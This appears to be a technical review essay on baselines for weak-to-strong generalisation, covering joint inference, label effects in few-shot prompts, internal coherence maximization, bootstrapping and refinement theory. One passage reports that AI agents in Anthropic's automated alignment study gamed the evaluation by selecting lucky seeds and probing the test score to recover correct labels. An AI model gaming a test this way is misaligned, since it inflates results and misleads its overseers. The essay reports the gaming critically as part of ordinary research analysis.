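$$\arg\max_{y_1,\ldots,y_N}\ \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid x_n, (x_1,y_1),\ldots,(x_{n-1},y_{n-1}))$$

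Each factor is the probability of one label given the inputs and labels before it. A set of labels scores well if each label is easy to predict from the others. With *N* = 1, the formula reduces to zero-shot prompting. With 100 yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of labels, too many to try. Gadetsky and colleagues approximate the search in two ways.

In one form of bootstrapped prompting, the model first labels each input zero-shot. It then relabels each input over several rounds, each time with a random selection of other inputs and their current labels in the prompt.

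The other approximation trains the model. The model proposes answers for a batch of inputs, a frozen copy of it computes the joint probability of those answers, and training makes sets of answers with high joint probability more likely. This can lead the model to give the same answer for every input, because a prompt full of "Yes" labels makes another "Yes" very probable. Gadetsky and colleagues prevent this with a term that rewards varied answers, which might do some harm on tasks where one label is rare.

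Averaged over the 13 datasets, the accuracies of Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | No correct labels | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain zero-shot prompt | 60.1% | |
| Examples in the prompt | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 83.1% | 90.1% |

The prompt-only version gained 19 points over the plain prompt. If a student trained on weak labels scored 75% on these tasks, it would beat the plain prompt by 15 points but trail the prompt-only version by 4. Comparing the student with the prompt-only version would be fair in terms of data, since both need unlabelled inputs.

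The method can only help a model that would do better with correctly labelled examples in its prompt than without them. The labels that fit together best can also be wrong. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by the type of answer they need, the trained version reached 61.9%, compared with 93.7% for fine-tuning on correct labels.

### Anthropic's optimised prompt

Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran Anthropic's April 2026 study, the one with the heavily optimised zero-shot prompt, mainly to find out whether AI agents can do alignment research, using weak-to-strong training as the test problem. They chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the weak supervisor and Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong student because the gap between the models was large, the supervisor did better than chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

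There were three tasks: choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to mathematics problems, and checking computer code. Each had a test set similar to the training data and another with different or harder material. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four training methods:

- training on all the weak labels;
- training only on the weak labels in which the supervisor was confident;
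- training on labels derived from the student's own zero-shot predictions;
- training the student to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge.

The fifth baseline was the zero-shot prompt, which Anthropic had already used with its own base models.

On the chat task, the best of the four training methods reached a PGR of 0.23, which the study uses as the human researchers' score. The prompt is not one of those four methods. A bar chart shows its PGR on each task, but the text gives only a general figure of about 0.2 for most of the baselines, along with a note that the student's zero-shot predictions were much weaker on code than on mathematics. The written results therefore don't show whether the prompt beat plain weak-label training on chat, mathematics or code. However, the best tuned training method closed less than a quarter of the gap on chat, so a prompt would not have needed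 to be very good to match it.

The prompt may also have been less suited to this student than "highly optimised" suggests. Anthropic had used it with other models, and in the *PMPO* transfer test, a prompt optimised for one model worked much worse on some others.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat, at a cost of about $18,000. Careful training made a large difference even without a prompt. One of the methods that used only the weak labels reached a PGR of 0.68 by training first on the half of the data where the supervisor was most confident and then on all of it.

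Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, combined the weak labels with zero-shot predictions. It asked the untrained student to compare the two replies, using several templates and both orders, and treated the result as a prior probability. It then updated this probability according to how reliable the weak label seemed. Suppose the prompts give reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers B. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such cases, the chance for A becomes

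$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 0.73$$

and the label changes to A. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time, the chance for A falls to 0.31 and the weak label stands. The student then trains on these corrected probabilities. A researcher who has both a good prompt and weak labels doesn't have to choose between them.

The chat scores are probably too high. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a tuning set. Some agents selected lucky random seeds, and some recovered correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says that the team detected and disqualified hacks of this kind.

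Wen, Qiu and colleagues then applied two of the methods found on chat to the other tasks, changing only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. They attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were poor on code. A weak prompt can therefore harm a training method that relies on the resulting predictions, as well as lower the baseline the method is compared with.

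The team had the same difficulty in its trial on a production model. It applied the method that corrects weak labels with zero-shot predictions to Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies, and the score improved by half a point, which is within the noise. Both Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describe this as a trial of the best method, but the full report identifies the method as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the 0.97 result remains untested at that scale.

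According to the full report, the base model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct the labels. The team measured them from a single answer token, "A" or "B", and suspects that this was the problem. It did not try letting the model reason before answering, or comparing the probabilities of longer continuations.

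## What the labels in a few-shot prompt contribute

A model can do badly with a zero-shot prompt because it fails to identify the task, even if it could answer correctly with a better prompt. Examples in the prompt help with this, but the usual few-shot prompt needs correct labels, which people who train on weak labels don't have. If examples help mainly for reasons other than their correct labels, these people can build a much stronger baseline from unlabelled data. Otherwise, they are limited to a zero-shot prompt.

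### Four things an example conveys

Take a prompt for judging film reviews, with examples like "Review: The plot drags. Sentiment: negative". Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, distinguish four things a model can pick up from such examples:

- the format, in this case a review followed by a label;
- the kind of input, in this case short opinions about films;
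- the set of possible labels, "positive" and "negative";
- the rule that links each review to its label.

Only the rule requires correct labels. Anyone with a pile of unlabelled reviews can supply the rest by giving each review a random label.

Min and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured how much performance dropped. They used six language models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3 with 175 billion, and put 16 examples in each prompt. They ran every model with both the direct method, which is ordinary prompting, and the channel method, which compares the probability the model assigns to the review given each label. They scored classification by F1 and multiple choice by accuracy.

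| What the examples no longer show | How Min and colleagues removed it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | Random labels from the right set | 0–5 points |
| The set of labels | Random English words as labels | 5–16 points (direct), 0–2 (channel) |
| The kind of input | Sentences from an unrelated collection of text | 3–16 points in most cases |
| The format | Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | Most or all of the benefit of having examples |

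Replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones lowers performance by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Min and colleagues conclude that the model already associates enthusiastic reviews with the word "positive" from pretraining, and that it mainly uses the examples to identify the task. They also point out that a prompt with random labels uses no labelled data, so models can perform much better without labels than people had thought.

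Some random labels are still right by chance, half of them when there are two possible labels. When Min and colleagues made every label wrong, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of examples on multiple-choice tasks but lost nearly 10 points on classification.

### Random labels and reversed labels

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes this conclusion and argues that averages over many datasets hide large effects on some of them. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J was as much as 80 points more accurate with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by up to 0.31 points on average for each percentage point of labels that were wrong. At that rate, random labels in a two-way task would lower accuracy by about 15 points. The effect was smallest on tasks that the model could barely do even with correct labels, and including such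 tasks lowers the average effect.

The paper also proposes a score for how much correct labels add, the ground-truth label effect ratio:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{\text{correct} - \text{random}}{\text{correct} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

To measure how much correct labels contribute, we can compare a prompt's accuracy with correctly labeled examples, with randomly labeled examples, and with no examples. If these accuracies are 80%, 75% and 60%, correctly labeled examples add 20 points, and 5 of those points are lost when the labels are random. The ratio is 5/20, or 0.25, so correct labels account for a quarter of the gain, and randomly labeled examples provide the rest.

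In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive". A model that ignores the labels should keep its accuracy, and one that follows them perfectly should get nearly everything wrong. Small models barely changed their answers. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about chance, and the largest models' accuracy fell far below it. Accuracy for text-davinci-002, from OpenAI's InstructGPT family, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%.

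As a rough calculation, suppose a model follows the reversed rule on a share *s* of questions and its own knowledge on the rest. Its accuracy is then

$$0.903\,(1 - s) + 0.097\,s$$

which equals 0.225 when *s* is about 0.84. So this model followed the prompt on roughly five questions out of six, against what it knew about the meaning of the words.

The two results are compatible. Reversed labels follow a consistent rule that a model can learn from the examples, whereas random labels give it no rule to learn, so it can fall back on what it learned in earlier training. The experiments also differed in scale. Min and colleagues used 16 examples per prompt, and most of their models had 13 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues used 16 examples per label and models with up to 540 billion parameters.

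Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested whether the effect of the labels depends on model size. They distinguish task recognition, in which the model identifies a familiar task from the examples, from task learning, in which it learns the rule from the pairs of inputs and labels. Random labels allow only recognition. To isolate learning, they removed any task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "positive" might be 1 in one prompt and 0 in the next, and the model had to work out the rule from the pairs.

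They ran both tests on 16 datasets with models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy with random labels was above guessing even for the smallest models, which gained 5 to 10 points from eight examples, but it stayed about the same as models grew and prompts got longer. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose steeply with model size and prompt length. It was mostly below accuracy with random labels for small models, and well above it for the largest models with 32 examples. Min and colleagues had therefore tested mainly in settings where accuracy comes mostly from recognizing the task.

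With random labels, accuracy stays flat as model size increases. This doesn't quite fit the formula in the section on model size, which splits prompted accuracy into knowledge (*k*) and recognition (*r*). Larger models have more knowledge, so they should score higher as soon as any examples make the task clear. Perhaps larger models also learn more from the random labels, and this offsets their gain in knowledge.

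Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, provide some support for this. They measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, which can change a lot while accuracy stays the same. Random labels lowered this probability in almost every case where correct labels beat guessing, and the drop grew with the number of examples and the size of the model. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on film reviews, average log-likelihood fell by 0.51, which makes the correct answer about 40% less probable on a typical review.

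Kossen and colleagues also tested a task that no model could have seen in training. Two of them took their private messages to each other and asked models who had written each one. With only the examples in the prompt to learn from, Llama 2 models did better than guessing, and larger ones did better still. So a model can learn something new from the labels in a prompt.

The labels in a prompt can't always override a model's pretrained preferences. When Kossen and colleagues used labels that contradicted those preferences, performance levelled off before the model had fully adopted the new rule. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for small models, which followed reversed labels on only about half of film reviews.

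The strong student in a weak-to-strong experiment is usually a large base model, the kind of model that labels affect most. Wei and colleagues compared the base model PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions. With all labels reversed, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell clearly below random guessing. A large base model should therefore gain more from good labels in its prompt than the 2022 averages imply, and lose more from consistently wrong ones.

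### Internal coherence maximization

If good labels help and nobody can supply them, the model might be able to produce them itself. Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed an algorithm for this, internal coherence maximization, or ICM. Like the joint inference of Gadetsky and colleagues, it searches for a set of labels that fit together well in the model's own estimation. For a labelled set *D*, the score is

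$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_{i} \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D)$$

The sum measures mutual predictability. Each term is the log-probability the model gives to one example's label when the prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. *I*(*D*) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The method needs the penalty for contradictions because mutual predictability alone, like joint inference, can favour giving every example the same label.

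Wen, Ankner and colleagues give an example with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, nor can claims 3 and 4. If exactly one claim in each pair is true, there are four possible sets of labels. Marking 2 and 4 as true gets a high score because both fit the same idea of harmlessness. Marking 1 and 3 as true would be just as consistent, but the model has learned what "harmless" and "true" mean, so it assigns this set a lower probability. The algorithm therefore needs label words with a familiar meaning, which in this case keep it from choosing the reverse of the intended rule.

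There are again too many combinations to check, so the algorithm builds the set gradually:

1. Choose eight examples and label them at random.
2. Choose another example and have the model label it, with the labelled examples in the prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, try the consistent combinations for the two and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher than before. If the score is lower by an amount *d*, keep it anyway with probability exp(−*d*/*T*).
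5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have a label.

The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth, so early on the search can escape from a bad start. Starting with eight random labels is a compromise. With none, the model has too little context about the task, and when the researchers started with random labels or zero-shot predictions for the whole dataset, the search often got stuck.

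The finished labels then go into a long prompt or serve as training data for the same model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested this on four datasets. In GSM8K, the model judges solutions to school mathematics problems. In TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it decides which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. In the author-gender task, it decides which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama base models with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the other three.

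| Dataset | Zero-shot prompt | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | |
| Author gender | about 65% | | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The last four columns show accuracy after fine-tuning, except for author gender, where the labels went into a prompt. Accuracy with the model's own labels was within about a point of accuracy with correct labels wherever the table has both. The model's labels beat those from human annotators on Alpaca and those from GPT-4o on every dataset, although GPT-4o had been trained extensively on human feedback. Zero-shot prompts to the chat versions of the Llama models also did much worse than ICM.

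The author-gender task is closest to the situation that weak-to-strong research imitates, because its human supervisors are worse at the task than the model. Five annotators labelled 48 pairs of posts for a prompt, and 53.8% of their labels were correct. Prompting the model with these labels failed to bring out its ability at the task, but prompting it with its own labels worked nearly as well as using correct ones.

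Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tested whether other labels of the same accuracy would work as well in a prompt as the ICM labels. They took correct labels and changed some at random until the set was exactly as accurate as the ICM labels. The ICM labels worked substantially better. The researchers suspect this is because ICM labels agree with the model's understanding of the task, even where the labels are wrong.

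ICM depends on that understanding. To show this, the researchers built a dataset of pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. A model has no reason to guess such a preference, and ICM did no better than chance. Wen, Ankner and colleagues' short summary of the work, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, lists this as one of two main limitations. The other is that the prompt has to hold many examples, so long inputs don't fit. In a later experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers avoided this by fine-tuning on the other examples instead of putting them in the prompt.

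The benchmarks may also have been in the Llama models' pretraining data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, partly because zero-shot accuracy was close to guessing. This is weak evidence, because their own results show that a model can score near 50% with a zero-shot prompt even when it is capable of 77% or more, and a zero-shot prompt could also fail to bring out memorised answers. Their better evidence comes from the production data for Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not in the model's pretraining data. With that data, an assistant trained without human labels matched one trained with them on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

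### Problems with the results

In January 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce ICM with the code its developers released. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65%, then fell to about 60%. Reporting the peak accuracy would have been unfair because finding the peak requires correct labels. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

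The original team confirmed that Shrivastava and colleagues had used the paper's settings. The post includes no explanation from the original team for the collapse, and the comments include no reply from Wen. The two teams share an author, Fabien Roger.

The failure doesn't show that the published results are wrong. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found them suspiciously good and reran the experiment several times, once from a file with the labels deleted. One of them also replicated the findings independently, on a different model with different code. But if the released code can collapse with the published settings, an outsider can't rely on it as a baseline. At least one other group has since used the algorithm. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to moral judgement in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

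On TruthfulQA, correct labels may also have leaked into the method through the consistency rule. Wen, Ankner and colleagues write that under this rule, two different answers to a question can't both be true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the version Wen, Ankner and colleagues actually used relies on the correct labels, because it requires answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels match and opposite labels if they don't.

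One question in the dataset asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government. Four of the proposed answers, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, have the same label in the dataset, and the rule forces the model to call them all true or all false. Rome is obviously a capital, so a model that confidently labels it false also gets the other three right, even if it couldn't classify them on their own. The four answers also contradict each other, so the model assigns a lower probability to a prompt that marks them all as true, which further favours the correct choice of marking them all as false.

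This leak probably inflates the 90.9% on TruthfulQA, but it can't account for most of that score. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues removed the consistency rule, results on this dataset became only moderately worse. The leak also affects the results of Shrivastava and colleagues, who kept the same rule for comparability. GSM8K and Alpaca don't have this problem because their rules use only the proposed answers.

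### How far random labels go

Shrivastava and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which parts of ICM make it effective. They identified five: examples with random labels, the reuse of predictions as new examples, a preference for confident predictions, logical consistency, and the search for mutual predictability. They built simple methods from the first four and left out the search, which takes the most compute. They used the same Llama models and the same datasets, with about 2,000 training examples each, and the corrected prompts described in the previous section.

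The simplest of these methods is a prompt with two examples, one labelled "True" and one "False" at random. The researchers express its accuracy as a share of the gap between a zero-shot prompt and a prompt with many correct labels. They also used each method to produce labels for fine-tuning, and compared the result with fine-tuning on correct labels:

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
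|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Reused predictions plus consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover GSM8K, Alpaca and TruthfulQA. For fine-tuning, the model labels 512 examples, trains on them, then labels the next 512 with its updated weights. It makes three passes through the data this way. In the "random labels" row, the model trains on the predictions it makes with random labels in its prompt, not on the random labels themselves.

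Correct labels help more on some datasets than on others. On Alpaca, a prompt with a single randomly labeled example came within one point of the accuracy of a prompt with correct labels. The model must have gained from seeing the format, since it can hardly have learned what makes a reply helpful from a label that is wrong half the time.

On GSM8K, four random-label examples raised accuracy by about 10 points, to about 61%, and adding more didn't help. With correct labels, accuracy kept rising, to about 68% with 16 examples. About 7 of the 17 points gained over zero-shot prompting therefore required labels that carry information. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' distinction between recognition, which needs only a few examples, and learning, which improves with more. On TruthfulQA, four random-label examples added about 13 points.

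Random labels can also reduce accuracy, and on author gender they made the model significantly less accurate than a zero-shot prompt. Even correct labels added only about 3 points there, so the instruction evidently made the task clear enough without examples. The random labels may simply have made it less clear. A careful comparison would therefore include both a zero-shot and a random-label baseline.

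### Bootstrapped prompting

Shrivastava and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap with bootstrapped prompting. In full, the method works as follows:

1. Take a random part of the unlabelled training set and label it with a zero-shot prompt.
2. Take another random part. For each example in it, build a prompt with eight of the earlier examples, four that the model called true and four that it called false.
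3. Record the model's predictions for the new part.
4. Use these predictions as the labels in a longer prompt, with 128 examples, to answer the test questions.

For fine-tuning, the last prompt has 32 examples, and the model trains on the resulting predictions.

On TruthfulQA, each round brought accuracy closer to that of a prompt with correct labels. On GSM8K, it took at least two rounds to see much improvement. Alpaca had little room for improvement, since random labels already did about as well as correct ones. On author gender, where random labels had done harm, one round was enough to match correct labels. Further rounds or longer prompts added at most one or two points. Starting from random-label predictions instead of zero-shot ones made little difference.

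A model can improve when the labels in its prompt are its own earlier answers. On GSM8K, zero-shot predictions are right only about half the time, hardly better than random labels. The second-round predictions are more accurate because they come from a prompt that makes the task clear, and the model can learn a rule from them in the third prompt. This would explain why GSM8K needs two rounds. On TruthfulQA, zero-shot predictions are more accurate to begin with, and one round already helps.

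The researchers tried reusing only the most confident predictions, keeping the 64 most confident "True" and 64 most confident "False" predictions out of 512. This helped on TruthfulQA in the first round, where confident predictions were much more accurate than average, but after more rounds it was hardly better than choosing predictions at random.

Logical consistency helped more. For each pair of Alpaca replies, the method has the model score two claims, that A is better and that B is better, and labels the higher-scoring claim true and the other false. For each GSM8K problem, it takes the solution the model rates highest, labels every solution with that final answer true, and labels the rest false. If the model rates no solution as more likely true than false, the method labels them all false.

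Fine-tuning on zero-shot predictions corrected in this way almost matched fine-tuning on correct labels on both datasets, without any examples in the prompt. It did not come as close on TruthfulQA, despite the leak. Shrivastava and colleagues applied the rules only to the training data. Applying them at test time would give the method an unfair advantage, since someone with a real question may have only one proposed answer. Each problem in the GSM8K test set has exactly one right and one wrong solution, so a consistency rule would let the model choose between the two instead of judging each separately.

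Bootstrapping also needs much less compute than ICM. Each time ICM evaluates a new label, it recomputes the probability of every label already assigned, so its compute grows with the square of the number of examples. With the 70-billion-parameter model on four high-end GPUs, ICM took hours to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes with prompts of up to 128 examples and in a few minutes with prompts of up to 32.

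The simple methods recover most of the gap only under favourable conditions. They are compared with fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct labels, and fine-tuning on about 30,000 does better than they do. The data also contains roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, and no property of the answers is more salient to the model than their correctness. In a follow-up, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used datasets without these advantages and found no technique that worked reliably.

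## How weak-label errors pass through a prompt and through training

A researcher can put a few weak labels in the strong student's prompt or train the student on all of them. In a prompt, the labels help the student work out which task the user wants, and it can then answer from its own knowledge. In training, every wrong label moves the student's weights a little towards reproducing the weak supervisor's mistakes. The same errors could therefore do little harm in a prompt but lasting harm in training. *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this difference and tests it on language models.

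In the main example, the student should learn to talk like a pirate. The researchers told Falcon-7B, a small model, to answer as a pirate and asked it who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in the right style but wrongly named John Wayne. They then showed GPT-3.5-Turbo, the strong student, a few of the weak model's pirate answers and asked it the same question. It copied the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

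The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on Falcon's answers. When they then asked it for words that rhyme with "instruct", it output a pirate greeting and no rhymes. Before fine-tuning, it had listed "conduct", "construct" and several others.

### Why more weak labels don't help

In the mathematical model, answers are numbers instead of text. The strong student has *K* concepts, which are ways of answering, such as "ordinary assistant" or "pirate". Its answer *y* to an input *x* follows

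$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \, \mathcal{N}(y;\ \beta_k^\top x,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here α*ₖ* is the share of the time the student uses concept *k* when the prompt gives no hint. The vector β*ₖ* determines the average answer under that concept, and σ² is the variance around that average. The target is a single concept with vector β\*. The weak supervisor uses a corrupted version of this concept, with vector β*_w*. The concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The supervisor's vector is at right angles to all the wrong concepts, and its overlap with the right one, *c* = β\*ᵀβ*_w*, is between 0 and 1.

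Naive fine-tuning fits a vector β to the weak labels *y*′ while staying close to the untrained student's average, β*_s* = Σ α*ₖ*β*ₖ*:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y'_i - \beta^\top x_i)^2 + \eta\,\lVert \beta - \beta_s \rVert^2$$

A larger η keeps the student closer to where it started, as short training does. (The paper's definition has a minus sign before the penalty, but its proof uses a plus, which is what keeps the student close.) Proposition 3.2 gives a lower bound on the expected error of the result:

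$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \frac{\epsilon_w^2 + \eta^2 \epsilon_s^2 + \eta\,(1-\alpha_*)(1-c)}{(1+\eta)^2}$$

If we scale the inputs to unit variance, the error is the squared distance between the learned vector and the right one. The supervisor's squared distance from the target is ε*_w*², and the untrained student's is ε*_s*². The last term arises because the two errors point partly in the same direction, so mixing supervisor and student doesn't cancel them.

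Suppose the student has two concepts and uses the pirate one 10% of the time, so α\* is 0.1. The supervisor's vector has length 1 and overlaps with the pirate concept by 0.8. Then ε*_w*² is 0.4, ε*_s*² is 1.62, and the bound depends on η like this:

| η | Weight on the weak labels | Lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| Very large | Near 0% | 1.62 |

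Slightly limiting how far training moves the student helps, but no value of η brings the bound below about 0.35. This is because training can only move the student along the line between its starting point and the supervisor, and the target isn't on that line. The bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, *n*, so adding more weak labels would not reduce the error.

This holds for systematic errors. If the supervisor is right on average and its labels only have extra random noise, the noise averages out. Training with η = 0 then approaches the right answer, although it needs more labels than it would with correct ones.

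### Refining the labels with a prompt

Somerstep and colleagues' alternative uses the prompt to repair the training data:

1. Take a few weakly labelled examples and set the other questions aside.
2. Put the examples in a prompt, followed by one of the other questions, and let the untrained strong student answer it.
3. Do this for every question, and replace the weak labels with the student's answers.
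4. Fine-tune the student on the new answers.

In the mathematical model, the student treats the examples as evidence about which concept is in use. It assumes that the labels are correct, which they aren't, but they only have to fit the right concept better than the others. In the numerical case, the supervisor's squared distance is 0.4 from the pirate concept and 2 from the ordinary one, so examples tend to favour the pirate. The paper proves that, up to a constant factor, the error after refinement is at most

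$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n} + \sum_{k \neq *} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_*}\, e^{-m\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{c^2}{36\,\sigma^2}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors, *n* is the number of relabelled questions and *m* is the number of examples in the prompt. The first part shrinks with more questions, and the second shrinks exponentially with more examples. If σ² is 0.1 in the numerical case, the second part is 3.7 with 5 examples, 0.26 with 20 and 0.001 with 50. A worse supervisor has a smaller *c*, so the prompt needs more examples to reach the same level.

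### Results on personas, biographies and mathematics

For the pirate experiment, four small models answered 100 questions, and the refinement prompts contained five of these answers. At test time, the student was not told to talk like a pirate. GPT-4o scored its answers from 1 to 10 for content and for style. Naive fine-tuning lowered the content score substantially, and more so when the weak answers were worse. Refinement kept content close to the untrained student's level.

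The researchers also compared refinement with two modified forms of weak training. One uses a chain, in which the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The other pairs every question with both the weak answer and the student's own answer. This stands in for the confidence loss, because OpenAI doesn't let outsiders change the loss when they fine-tune its models. For GPT-4o-mini on questions from TruthfulQA, the scores for content and style were:

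| Weak supervisor | Refinement | Chain | Weak and own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7.33 / 7.99 | 3.79 / 8.42 | 7.92 / 2.38 |
| Gemma 2B | 7.07 / 7.70 | 5.29 / 8.47 | 6.45 / 5.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.07 / 7.85 | 3.12 / 7.87 | 7.18 / 3.57 |
| Falcon 7B | 7.58 / 5.70 | 2.88 / 4.49 | 6.14 / 3.57 |

The chain usually transfers the style but damages the content. Adding the student's own answers protects the content but loses most of the style, as the bound predicts for a larger η. Only refinement does reasonably well on both with most supervisors.

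In a second experiment, which has exact figures for naive fine-tuning, the researchers had a language model insert factual errors into short biographies of 52 famous women. They wanted the student to write about women more often without learning the errors. Here they refined the labels by showing the student one flawed biography at a time and asking it to improve the text.

| Student | Training data | Accuracy (0–10) | Stories about women |
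|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | None | 8.97 | 71% |
| | Flawed biographies | 7.80 | 100% |
| | Improved biographies | 9.03 | 96% |
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 8.76 | 92% |
| | Flawed biographies | 6.81 | 100% |
| | Improved biographies | 8.77 | 98% |

The accuracy test used the same 52 women, so the lower scores show that the student learned specific false facts, but not necessarily that it became less accurate in general. Refinement didn't remove every error. One improved biography credits an engineer with saving the crew of a fictional ship from the corrupted version.

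On mathematics problems, training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak solutions often made it substantially worse, while training it on refined solutions improved it. GPT-4o-mini gained little even from refined solutions.

Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak supervision has worked only if the student outperforms the same model without weak-label training. They criticise Burns and colleagues for leaving out this comparison. Burns and colleagues did prompt their models on seven tasks, but their main score, PGR, does not take those results into account.

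The pirate experiment lacks a prompting baseline. The weak models talked like pirates because the researchers had asked them to, and GPT-3.5-Turbo could presumably have followed the same instruction. A variant of refinement comes close to this baseline. The student reads some weak answers, summarises their style in one sentence, and then answers new questions with that sentence as its instruction. Training on these answers also raised the style score. This variant uses the weak labels only to help write an instruction, and a person who can describe the task could write one without them.

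### If the student lacks the concept

The theory depends most on the assumption that the target is already one of the student's concepts, or a blend of them. Suppose instead that the pirate vector is at right angles to both of the student's concepts. Any answer to a prompt is a mixture of those two, and the closest mixture has an error of 1.5. Training on the weak labels with η = 0 can produce answers outside these mixtures, and its error falls to about 0.4 with enough data. The ranking therefore reverses, and training on flawed labels beats every prompt. The invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues' algorithm failed to find, is a real task of this kind.

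The supervisor's errors must also not resemble another concept. If a supervisor repeats popular misconceptions, and the student has learned both the facts and the misconceptions, the examples fit "what most people believe" better than "what is true". Adding more examples then increases the probability the student assigns to the wrong concept. Somerstep and colleagues exclude this case by assumption and call it "obviously problematic". They had a similar problem with the biographies. When they prompted the student to infer the intended values from the flawed texts, it also picked up the misrepresentation of women's achievements, so they had it correct one biography at a time.

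The pessimistic result for training also depends on the set-up. In three other theories from 2024, by Lang and colleagues, Charikar and colleagues, and Wu and Sahai, a strong student can improve substantially on its supervisor through plain training on weak labels. These theories make different assumptions about how the student represents the task. The bound explains why systematic errors can survive any amount of data, but it is not a general law that students inherit every error, since Burns and colleagues' students often beat their supervisors.

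### What refinement leaves uncorrected

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, concludes that refinement also has an error that more data can't remove. The distribution of the refined labels is

$$q_{\text{re}}(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(y \mid x, k)\,\hat{q}(k \mid x)$$

where *q̂*(*k* | *x*) is the share of prompts after which the student uses concept *k*. If the student answers as a pirate after 85% of the prompts and as an ordinary assistant after the rest, 15% of the new training set has the wrong style. Relabelling ten times as many questions doesn't change that share. The earlier theorem is consistent with this, because its error disappears only as the number of examples in each prompt grows, and the follow-up keeps that number fixed.

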